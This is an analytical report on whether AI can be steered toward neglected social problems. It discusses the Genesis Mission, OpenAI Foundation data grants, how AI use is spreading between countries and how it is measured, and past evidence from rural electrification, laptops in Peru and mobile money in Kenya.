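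Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on fusion research and announces that $30 million of it will now go to Genesis projects. If its scientists would have spent $10 million of that on AI anyway, the mission has moved $20 million from other fusion research to AI without increasing total spending. This may still be a good decision, but the benefit is only what the AI projects discover with the $20 million minus what the other research would have discovered with it, which nobody announces.

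The companies' contributions raise the same problem. Host reported in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (2026) that firms contribute partly in the hope of future revenue. A company usually values the computing it donates at the price it charges customers, which can be far more than the computing costs to provide. If a laboratory would have bought the same service anyway, the gift leads to new research only if the laboratory spends the money it saves on research.

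The department could measure some of the mission's effect fairly cheaply. Its first call for projects drew the largest response in its history, so it must have rejected many teams that scored only slightly below the winners. It could keep the scores and compare both groups after five years, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical research grants. It could also run a randomised trial by allocating some of the computing time by lottery among qualified teams. Rejected teams might buy similar AI tools elsewhere and do nearly as well, which would mean that the awards had added little.

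Neither method would reveal the mission's effect on science as a whole. A winning team may publish data that helps the losing teams, or its grant may come out of the budget of a field whose researchers never applied. Detecting these effects would require tracking total spending and results by field from before the mission began.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, has much more freedom to choose problems than a government department. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. It pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, but set no deadline for spending the money. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It now lists three programmes, on life sciences, resilience to AI, and civil society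 and philanthropy.

The foundation's first life sciences programme, AI for Alzheimer's, began in April 2026. The foundation chose Alzheimer's because the disease affects many families and because the foundation believes AI can help scientists develop better treatments. Lack of demand has not held back an Alzheimer's drug, so the programme will add most if it funds work that drug companies avoid, such as research into the causes of the disease.

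There is a stronger case that the second programme funds work that would not otherwise happen. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants in September to create and preserve scientific data. It argues that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. For example, suppose a dataset would cost $20 million to make and would save each of 30 drug companies $3 million. Together the companies would save $90 million, but any company that paid for the dataset alone would lose $17 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. A funder that doesn't need to earn the money back could pay for it instead.

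Three of the grants give an idea of the range.

- OpenADMET will measure how small molecules behave in the body and run open competitions to predict it. Mahajan and Trefethen point out that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because this behaviour is hard to predict. A 2022 review of failed trials blamed toxicity for about 30% of failures and poor drug-like properties for another 10% to 15%, so better predictions could help a lot. But the largest group, 40% to 50%, failed because the drug did not work.
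- CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drugs and publish them. These contain animal tests, manufacturing details and letters from the FDA, most of which never appear in scientific papers. A company that has given up on a drug gains little from publishing its file and may help a competitor by doing so.
- A team at the University of North Carolina will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. Designers of these vaccines now read a tumour's genes to guess which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The team will measure those targets directly in hundreds of tumours, along with how strongly patients' immune systems react to them.

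There is good evidence that open data encourages research and product development. When the human genome was being sequenced, the company Celera sequenced some genes first and restricted the use of its data for up to two years. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these genes led to 20% to 30% less later research and product development than genes that were public from the start. In a more famous example, Google DeepMind trained its AI system AlphaFold on protein structures that scientists had been depositing in a public archive since the 1970s.

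The $125 million is 0.5% of the foundation's pledge, so the programme could become far larger. Open data directs a technology only loosely, because anyone may use the data. Researchers in Malawi will have free access to the cancer data, but vaccines made separately for each patient suit hospitals that can sequence tumours.

### Two programmes with results

Google DeepMind briefly used AlphaFold to favour neglected diseases. In January 2022 it added predicted protein structures for 27 organisms to its free database, including 17 that cause neglected tropical diseases. This took little effort, since the system predicts a parasite's protein structures as easily as a human's. Six months later it released predictions for nearly every known protein, so the earlier choice gave researchers on those diseases a six-month head start. When an AI system can produce results this easily, its owner may do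 more good by releasing everything than by choosing carefully what to release.

Google DeepMind reports that the database has more than three million users, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. It has also publicised an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of laboratory that adopts new tools early, rather than to AlphaFold itself. The analysis also measures research output, and developing a treatment from a new structure takes much more work.

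India's government chose to apply AI to a problem that poor farmers face, which is deciding when to plant. Farmers who plant before steady rain begins can lose their seed. In the summer of 2025, the agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The monsoon came early that year and then stalled for about three weeks, and the forecasts had warned of the pause. The two main AI models came from Google and Europe's weather centre. Neither was made for Indian farmers, and researchers tested which models best predicted the dates that matter for planting.

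The ministry sent the messages too widely to leave a good comparison group, but an earlier randomised trial in 250 Indian villages tested similar information, using forecasts made without AI. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted about 22% less land. The AI models made forecasts available for far more of the country, and the government already had the farmers' telephone numbers.

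### What a developer can and cannot control

A company that makes AI models can influence their use by charging less to charities or in poor countries. It can give chosen researchers free access, as Anthropic's AI for Science programme does with credits worth up to $20,000. It can reserve computing power for a project, which matters most when capacity is short and paying customers would otherwise use it. It can also build a product for one group of users, such as a model that understands spoken Hausa or a research tool that works on a slow connection.

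These measures work best when the main obstacle to a project is the cost or design of the AI. Free credits may be decisive for a small laboratory that wants to search a million molecules, but they do very little for one that already has a molecule and needs $50 million for a trial.

Once a company sells a model for any use, its customers choose the problems. Large developers forbid some uses, such as designing weapons, but this doesn't lead anyone to work on sleeping sickness. The developer also doesn't set the price of a drug that a customer discovers with its model. It could offer a contract that discounts computing if the customer sells the drug cheaply in poor countries. However, several companies sell models of similar ability, so a customer that disliked the condition could buy from a competitor. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,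 also gives up control over the model's price and who can use it.

Google DeepMind kept more control over AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which also predicts how proteins bind to possible drugs. It lets academics use the model for non-commercial work, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs for profit. The restriction on commercial use protects Isomorphic's market, but an owner could use the same kind of licence to protect a social purpose.

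Efforts directed at chosen problems also have far less money than general AI development. In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, most of it for AI. Even if the federal and company commitments to Genesis, about $7.5 billion, were all new money spent within the year, they would equal only 1.2% of that. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion would add less than 0.2%. General spending will help with chosen problems too, since a data centre built for office software can also run a protein model, but whoever rents the data centre decides how much of its capacity to use that way.

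### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

AI may also change which problems scientists choose to study. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers, dating back to 1980, relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects more than a year earlier.

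Hao and colleagues then compared the range of subjects the papers covered. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far groups of papers spread out. Research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range than research that did not. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues attribute this to AI drawing scientists toward subjects where data is already plentiful, so that they automate established fields more than they open new ones.

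The 4.6% narrowing is modest, and the study doesn't fully establish that AI caused it. Scientists in data-rich subjects had more reason to adopt AI, so AI papers would cluster there even if nobody had changed subject. Most of the study period also came before today's language models, which can help with tasks that need no large dataset. Still, the career rewards give young scientists a strong reason to choose subjects where AI works well. This would reinforce the advantage that well-studied diseases already have with drug companies.

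Satellite images provide some evidence that public data could work against this. Images from America's Landsat satellites once cost thousands of dollars each, and sharing them was restricted. Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan found in 2020 that when the images became cheap and easy to share, scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained the most. The newcomers often studied neglected regions near their homes and introduced new topics.

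The effect depends on which data funders collect. Landsat photographed the whole planet, including places few scientists had studied, whereas another large dataset on common tumours might draw even more people into cancer research. Mahajan and Trefethen list scarcity among the qualities they look for in a dataset, which should help if they apply that criterion to neglected diseases as well as neglected kinds of measurement. The Genesis Mission relies more on data the government already has, much of it about physics and nuclear engineering. IFP therefore advises the Department of Energy to keep funding ordinary research in fields that lack the data or instruments AI needs.

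## How earlier general-purpose technologies and AI have spread between countries

Poor countries have usually received new technologies later than rich ones and then used them less. The lower use has done more lasting damage to their incomes than the delay. Even in a rich country, a technology can take decades to bring much benefit, as electricity did in American factories.

### Why factory owners waited for electricity

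By 1990, American companies had spent heavily on computers, but their productivity was growing slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published that year, the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. Nearly twenty years after the first power stations opened in New York and London, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and productivity jumped after that.

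Owners gained most once they gave each machine its own motor, but David argued that they had good reasons to wait. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, he attributed the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam and water power.

For example, suppose a steam factory spends $10 on fuel and labour for each unit it makes. An electric factory would spend only $6, but either kind of factory costs another $5 a unit to build. A company that needs a new factory will choose electricity, at $11 a unit instead of $15. An owner who has already paid for a steam factory compares $11 with $10 and keeps it. Each makes the cheaper choice, so electricity spreads slowly even though it is the better technology.

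Modern electric factories appeared first in growing industries, such as tobacco, metal products and transport equipment, because companies there were building new factories anyway. Elsewhere, owners mostly waited for their old buildings to wear out. Meanwhile, many of them tried a compromise called group drive, in which one motor turned several machines through the existing shafts. They often kept the old engines and belts as spare capacity, so a factory had more equipment for much the same output, and its measured productivity could fall.

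This reasoning suggests that poor countries should have an advantage. A country with few steam factories has little to scrap and can start with electric ones, much as many Africans got mobile phones without ever having a landline. Sometimes this happens, but over two centuries it has not been enough to stop poor countries from falling behind.

### Later arrival and lighter use

The best evidence comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018), which follows 25 technologies in 139 countries. The technologies range from the mechanical spindle of 1779 to the internet, which the authors date to 1983. The paper measures some by output, such as tons of steel from electric furnaces, and others by the number of machines, such as computers.

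Their method relies on the shape of a diffusion curve, such as the logarithm of a country's telephone lines, relative to the size of its economy, plotted against time. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, and it has much the same shape in every country. If telephones arrive thirty years later in one country than in another, the later country's curve lies thirty years further to the right. This shift is the adoption lag. If a country has fewer telephones for the size of its economy, regardless of when they arrived, its whole curve is lower. The height of the curve measures the intensity of use.

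Leaving out some adjustments for wages and for conditions that affect all technologies, the equation is:

ln(use / income) = intensity + b × t + c × ln(t − invention year − lag)

Here t is the current year, and b and c are the same in every country for a given technology. The last term, which contains the number of years since the technology arrived, makes the curve flatten.

For example, suppose a technology invented in 1900 reached one country in 1910 and another in 1950. In 1960 the first country has had it for 50 years and the second for 10, so the last term is growing five times as fast in the second country. A steep curve indicates a recent arrival, even if nobody recorded the date. By 2010 the two countries have had the technology for 100 and 60 years, and the late start matters much less, so a large gap that remains is mostly a difference in intensity.

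This works only if the data include the early, curved part of a technology's adoption path. In many cases they did not, so Comin and Mestieri kept about 65% of their estimates. In those estimates, the average lag was 42 years, and the average intensity outside the West was 47% of the Western level. Their "West" is a group of 17 rich countries that includes Japan.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
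|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags shortened everywhere, and fastest in poorer countries. The trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the others. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap fell from roughly four decades to three or four years.

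Intensity moved the other way. The trend line for non-Western countries falls from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983. (The average of 47% looks high beside these figures, apparently because it includes the Western countries themselves. The trend line implies an average of a little under 40% for the rest.)

Intensity has declined much less regularly than lags have. Invention dates explain only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the table shows that countries used cars and tractors less, relative to the West, than they later used computers and mobile phones. Small differences between rows mean little because each row covers a different set of countries, but the trend is still a weak basis for predicting that poor countries will use AI even less than they have used the internet.

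### How much of the income gap this explains

Comin and Mestieri then built a model economy to study how these patterns would affect incomes. In the model, a technology adds more to output the earlier it arrives and the more intensively people use it. Technical progress speeds up in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, from a pace that would raise incomes by 0.2% a year to one that would raise them by 2%. The West and the rest of the world differ only in when technologies arrive and how intensively people use them.

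In Comin and Mestieri's model, the income gap grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The real gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so they conclude that technology accounts for about 75% of the change. Under other plausible assumptions, the gap in the model grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.3.

They also ran the model holding each of the two differences constant in turn. When intensity outside the West stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. When lags stayed at their pre-industrial length, the income gap grew by a factor of 3.5. Late arrival produced about half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries catch up, but their low intensity of use more than offset this.

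Poor countries may use less technology because they are poor, in which case the model has cause and effect reversed. Comin and Mestieri partly address this objection by measuring use relative to income, which assumes that demand for a technology doubles when income doubles. When they allowed demand to grow faster than income, as it did historically in the United States, Britain and France, the factor was 2.6. The result therefore holds despite this objection, but an accounting exercise can't prove that using technology more intensively would have made a particular country richer by the amount the model implies.

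The model also does not explain why intensity diverged. In the equation, intensity is whatever remains after the lag and the other adjustments, so it could reflect taxes, missing roads, scarce credit, or established firms that lobby against a competitor. Comin and Mestieri found no sign that recent technologies need more capital than old ones, and they could not explain the divergence by whether a technology is general-purpose or whether its products are easy to trade. Differences between countries do not readily explain it either, because geography has hardly changed in 200 years and the quality of institutions has become more similar.

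A lack of complementary investment and inappropriate technology, such as seeds that resist pests not found locally, are both plausible causes of the divergence, but nobody has measured how much of it either explains. A donor who wants AI to help poor countries can shorten the lag by paying for access, but cannot tell from two centuries of data what else to fund.

### How many people use AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which sells AI products. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool, such as a chatbot or an image generator, in a given period. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The share was 18.8% for the world, 28.8% for the Global North (rich industrial countries) and 16.2% for the Global South (most of Africa, Latin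 America and developing Asia), as the Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026.

Earlier figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
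| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has grown by two percentage points since late 2025, but the ratio has stayed close to 1.8 because the share of users rose by similar proportions, about 17% in the North and 15% in the South. When two groups start at different levels and grow at almost the same rate, the gap in percentage points widens, so a wider gap alone doesn't mean the South is failing to adopt AI.

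The gap can also be measured in years. The South's share was 16.2% in mid-2026, still well below the North's 22.9% in early 2025. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach 22.9% in about mid-2028, roughly three years after the North. That would be a short delay by historical standards, although a count of users can't distinguish late arrival from light use, whereas Comin and Mestieri's curves can.

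A country's AI use is closely linked to its income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's account of its method, reports a correlation of 0.83 between a country's rank in AI use and its rank in income per person. But leading in invention does not guarantee wide use. The United States, a leading developer of AI, ranked only 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33% of working-age people using it, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with more than 70%.

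### How Microsoft makes the estimate

Microsoft can't count AI users directly. It starts with Windows computers and tablets whose owners let it collect diagnostic data, and checks whether they visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. It then extends the result to everybody else:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for phones

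In an imaginary country, 30% of Windows users visit an AI tool and 40% of working-age people have a computer or tablet. Multiplying these gives 12% of working-age people using AI on a computer. If the country's general web traffic is 1.5 times as heavy on phones as on computers, Microsoft assumes the same ratio for AI use, which gives 18% on phones. Some people use AI on both. Microsoft treats the two as independent, so the overlap is 12% of 18%, or about 2%. Subtracting it from the sum of 12% and 18%, so that nobody is counted twice, gives a final estimate of 28%.

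More than half of that estimate comes from an assumption about phones, for which Microsoft has no AI usage data of its own. The share is even larger in poor countries, where few people own computers. If students in Lagos used chatbots on their phones far more or far less than ordinary web traffic suggests, the estimate would not change.

Other adjustments may raise or lower the estimates for poor countries. The formula for computer ownership has a minimum value of 0.1, which may raise estimates for countries with very few devices by keeping them from falling close to zero. Where the ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the average instead, which may lower a country's estimate. Microsoft also gives a single regional estimate to countries with too little data, so Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five of their neighbours share one.

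Microsoft also moves a country's result toward the world average when data is missing. If people in a country share diagnostic data at half the average rate, Microsoft uses the midpoint between that country's result and the world average. This matters mainly in Europe, where many users refuse to share data. Coverage is also poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

A small difference in rank between two countries therefore means very little. The broad difference between North and South is more believable because it fits what is known about internet access. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable access, according to a figure that Misra and colleagues cite. Changes over time are also more reliable than levels if Microsoft keeps its method the same, although its 2025 figures cover half-years and its 2026 figures cover quarters.

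### Trying AI and relying on it

The share of people who have used AI is a better measure of how widely it has spread than of how heavily people use it. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the figure counts a single visit the same as daily use. A student who once asked a chatbot for a poem and an engineer who has AI agents writing software all day each count as one user, though the engineer may use thousands of times as much computing. Two countries could therefore both report 30% and differ enormously in how much work AI does there.

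The share of people who use AI in the South is 56% of the North's, but this figure is not comparable with Comin and Mestieri's 47%. Microsoft divides users by population, while Comin and Mestieri divide use by the size of the economy. If income per person in the South were a fifth of the North's, the South would have almost three times as many AI users per dollar of income as the North, but that would not show that its companies use AI more intensively.

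A better measure would be how much computing a country's people and firms use for AI, or how much they spend on it, relative to national income. AI companies know much of this from their own records. But neither measure would distinguish a clinic that uses AI to write letters from one that uses it to decide which patients to see first. Similarly, a 1910 survey of electrified factories would have counted those that had one big motor and all the old belts, even though their owners had gained very little.

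The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* draws the same distinction between access and results. It reports that AI is reaching every region, but that some countries are much better than others at using it to raise output, create jobs and improve public services. It attributes the gap to weaknesses in electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. Earlier technologies needed most of the same complements.

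### Whether AI will spread differently

Many AI researchers doubt that the history of electricity is a good guide to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the opposing case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon it has effects. In one of their examples, slow clinical trials delay new drugs however quickly AI discovers them.

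Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such obstacles as permanent. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and how regulators could change their procedures. They criticise both AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that in fields where mistakes can kill people, AI comes into use decades after it is invented.

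Some people expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because its users need less new equipment. To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 needed motors, wiring and eventually a new building. A new AI model runs in a distant data centre, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counted more than 1.2 billion users in less than three years, a faster start than the internet's. When a company improves its model, users in Nairobi can get the new version on the same day as users in New York.

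AI is also getting cheaper very quickly, and some of it is free. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its models. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions, helped by partnerships with companies such as Huawei. This shows that price and distribution affect which AI tool people choose. It is weaker evidence that they increase the number of people using AI, since some DeepSeek users would otherwise have used another chatbot.

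AI can arguably supply some of the missing skills. A shopkeeper who has never studied accounting can ask an AI system to explain her accounts in her own language, aloud if she can't read well, and then ask how to reorganise her stock. If lack of knowledge keeps intensity of use low, AI could partly remove that obstacle, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do to the same extent. An electric motor, for example, was no help in redesigning a factory.

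South Korea provides some evidence that language affects the spread of AI. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. However, the government was promoting AI in schools and public services at the same time, and a fashion for AI-made cartoon images brought in many first-time users. South Korea is also rich and has excellent internet access. Improving AI's performance in Hausa or Amharic would remove only one of several obstacles facing people who speak those languages.

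AI can't supply reliable electricity, laboratory equipment or a bank loan. It can tell a nurse that a patient probably needs a drug, but the clinic may not have it. Management advice may also be harder for AI to get right than exam answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and reorganising a hospital is very open-ended. This gap could close. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says its comparison of AI with normal technologies holds unless something like recursive self-improvement occurs, in which AI automates AI research.

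Much of the evidence on each side concerns a different stage of a technology's spread. The rapid growth in users shows that AI is arriving quickly, but the lags before new technologies arrive have been shrinking for two centuries, and the internet took only six years on average to reach the countries in Comin and Mestieri's data. The argument from organisations concerns what happens after arrival, so user counts cannot refute it. Showing that AI is different would require evidence that firms and public services in poor countries are using it intensively, and getting results, within a few years of its arrival.

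How quickly AI spreads will probably vary by task. One person with a phone can use it to translate a contract or identify a crop disease from a photograph, and can act on the result without anyone else having to change how they work. Uses like these could spread through poor countries much faster than electricity did. The World Bank recommends that developing countries concentrate on cheap AI tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs, instead of building the most advanced models. A hospital that wants to use AI to shorten its waiting lists, however, has to change its records, its staffing and the way its doctors make decisions, and a better model will not make all of those changes for it.

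## What happened when electricity, computers and phones were taken to the poor

Governments and charities often try to direct the benefits of a technology by taking it to people who don't have it. Economists have measured what happened when poor people got electricity, laptops, mobile money and fast internet, whether through planned programmes or ordinary businesses. The gains varied from large to close to zero, even for the same technology.

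### Electricity on American farms

In 1930, 85% of American homes that were not on farms had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did. Power companies expected to lose money in the countryside, where a mile of line served about three customers, compared with 50 to 200 in a city. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap loans for building power lines and wiring farms. By 1960 nearly every farm had electricity.

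In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017; journal version 2020) measured the results in 2,162 rural counties. Simply comparing counties that got electricity early with those that got it late could mislead, because power companies may have connected the most promising counties first. Lewis and Severnini therefore used the openings of more than 600 large power plants. Companies chose the sites with construction costs and city customers in mind, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the power. But a nearby plant made it cheaper to connect local farms, so some counties got electricity early for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects.

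Lewis and Severnini estimated the value of electricity from land prices, because people will pay more for land if electricity makes it a better place to live or farm. From the rise in farmland values, they calculated that a typical farm household would have given up 24% of its annual income to have electricity, or about $2,400 a year in 1990 dollars. Under the federal programme, a mile of line cost less than $7,200. With four farms to the mile, that is less than $1,800 per farm, which is below the benefit from a single year. The 24% is a rough figure, however, because a power plant ten miles closer raised farmland values by less than half a percent, and Lewis and Severnini had to scale this up a long way to estimate the value of connecting every farm.

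Electricity hardly changed local incomes at first. About 60% of the benefit came from better homes, so a study that measured only income would have missed most of it. A washing machine saved roughly nine hours of work a week, and a pump saved a typical household a mile of walking a day to fetch water.

By 2000, counties that got electricity early had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late. Some of those people would otherwise have lived in other counties, so the difference is better evidence of where growth happened than of how much growth electricity caused.

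Farm families could also afford to use the power. In 1934 the government set up two agencies that helped people borrow for wiring and appliances. Lewis and Severnini attribute part of the large gain to this credit.

### Connections in Kenya and India

By 2014, Kenya's government had brought electricity to most of the country's rural markets, secondary schools and clinics, but many homes close to the lines still had none. A connection cost a household $398, in places where annual income per person was mostly below $1,000. The national power company put its own cost at $1,435 per connection.

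*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020) reports a randomised trial in 150 Kenyan communities that measured how much households would pay for an electricity connection. The researchers offered different subsidies to randomly chosen groups of households and counted how many connected at each price. Almost everyone accepted a free connection, but cutting the price by 57%, to about $171, raised the share of households that connected by less than 25 percentage points. In total, households were willing to pay only about a fifth of what the connections cost to build.

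Lee and colleagues surveyed households about 16 and 32 months after connection and found no meaningful effects on their economic circumstances, health or children's test scores. Newly connected households used very little electricity.

Electricity may be worth more to poor families than they can pay at once. The discounts were temporary, so a household that could not raise the money in time appears in the data as one that did not want a connection. The International Growth Centre's *The social and economic impacts of electrification* also notes that red tape and unreliable power may have reduced demand, and that leakage of funds and materials raised the cost. A better-run power company might therefore have got better results.

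India's national programme was much larger. It began in 2005 and covered more than 400,000 villages. By 2011 it had paid out about $5.45 billion and connected 17.5 million households, roughly one in five of the rural households without power. It gave free connections to households below the poverty line and built lines for irrigation pumps and small businesses.

In the programme's first phase, a village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) compared villages just above this limit with villages just below it, which were otherwise much alike. It also compared districts that received money in the first phase with districts that had to wait. Households in the early districts used on average only about 4 kilowatt-hours more electricity a month, enough to run a 25-watt bulb for five hours a day. After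 three to five years, the programme had raised spending per person by at most 2% in the villages near the limit and at most 8% across the early districts, and it may not have raised it at all.

Because these averages include many households that the programme never reached, Burlig and Preonas estimated what full electrification would have achieved and compared twenty years of benefits with the costs. In a village of 300 people the annual return was 0%, meaning the benefits only just covered the costs. It was 13% in a village of 1,000 and 33% in a village of 2,000. Governments commonly want at least 10% to 12%. The 33% is very uncertain, because the data for large villages are too imprecise to rule out a tripling of spending per person. However, only large villages showed signs of business growth.

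### Why the same technology did so much more in some places

Village size affects both costs and benefits. A line to a village costs less per household when more households share it. A larger village also has more customers for a flour mill or a welding shop, and probably better links to the nearest town. Little changed in the small villages that India's programme reached, perhaps because businesses there had too few customers. A lack of power for businesses can't be the whole reason, because the programme supplied it there too.

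Electricity was still worth its cost on American farms, even though they were more scattered than the houses in any Indian village. The difference is probably what people could do with the power. An American dairy farmer could borrow to buy a milking machine, which halved milking time, and could sell the milk in a large market. A Kenyan family living on a few hundred dollars per person a year could run some lights and charge a phone.

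Economists disagree partly because they measured different things. Land prices include the value of comfort and saved labour, which surveys of spending largely leave out. But Lee and colleagues measured what households would pay, which should include comfort, and still found a low value. In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, the same team gives other reasons for the disagreement, including differences in who gets connected and how far the benefits can spread to others. Burlig and Preonas point out that the studies reporting the largest gains tend to cover whole regions, where factories could get power as well as homes.

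*Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, by Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, followed 41 Rwandan communities for up to a decade after the grid arrived. Nearly half of the households still had no connection. Households used little electricity and owned few appliances, and neither had increased over time. Poor communities may need more than ten years, just as American factories needed time, but if families were gradually buying what they needed to use the power, some growth should have been visible by then. The technology reached these villages but intensity of use stayed low, which is the pattern Comin and Mestieri found across countries.

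### Laptops in Peru

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded One Laptop per Child, a charity that designed a cheap, sturdy computer for children in poor countries. He hoped to sell it to governments for $100, but it cost nearly twice that. More than 40 countries took part. Peru's government ran the largest programme, spending more than $200 million on over 800,000 laptops.

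Peru gave laptops to some rural primary schools by lottery, which allowed a randomised trial. Julián Cristia and colleagues studied the first 15 months and published their results in 2017. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* reports that they found no effect on academic achievement or enrolment. Yet schools in the programme went from about one computer for every eight pupils to more than one per pupil, and pupils used computers much more at school and at home.

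Benefits could have appeared later, as those children grew up in an economy full of computers. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Laptops in the long run*, using ten years of official records from 531 schools. Pupils at schools with laptops were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enter university, and they did no better in secondary school. The researchers also found some evidence that the programme slowed pupils' progress from one grade to the next. The working paper version (2024) reports that pupils became better at using computers but did not improve in broader cognitive skills.

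Peru's laptop programme probably lacked the teaching needed to make the computers useful. The working paper concludes that technology does little for schools unless the teachers who are meant to use it get enough support. According to the Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, successful programmes in other developing countries often combined computers with extra lessons and guidance. Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues studied one such programme at after-school centres in Delhi, where software adjusted its exercises to each child's level and staff supervised small groups. They reported in 2019 that children who won a place by lottery made large gains in maths in under five months. Peru's schools had neither this kind of software nor the extra teaching, though the Delhi trial couldn't separate the effects of the two.

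### Mobile money in Kenya

Mobile money reached poor Kenyans through a business. Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, launched M-PESA in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who adds the amount to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send money by text message, and the recipient can collect cash from an agent near home. The service works on the cheapest phones and requires no bank account or internet connection.

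By 2018, 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money, according to ITIF's *The adoption of mobile money in Kenya lifted 194,000 households* (2018). The main complementary investment was the network of 110,000 agents, about 40 times the number of cash machines in the country (CGAP, *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?*). Safaricom paid existing shopkeepers a commission to act as agents, so it didn't have to build shops.

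*The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) compared households that gained more M-PESA agents nearby between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained fewer. Several years later, the first group was spending more per person, and the difference was larger for households headed by women. Extrapolating to all of Kenya, Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business or retail. MIT News noted at the time that the reasons for these changes were still unclear.

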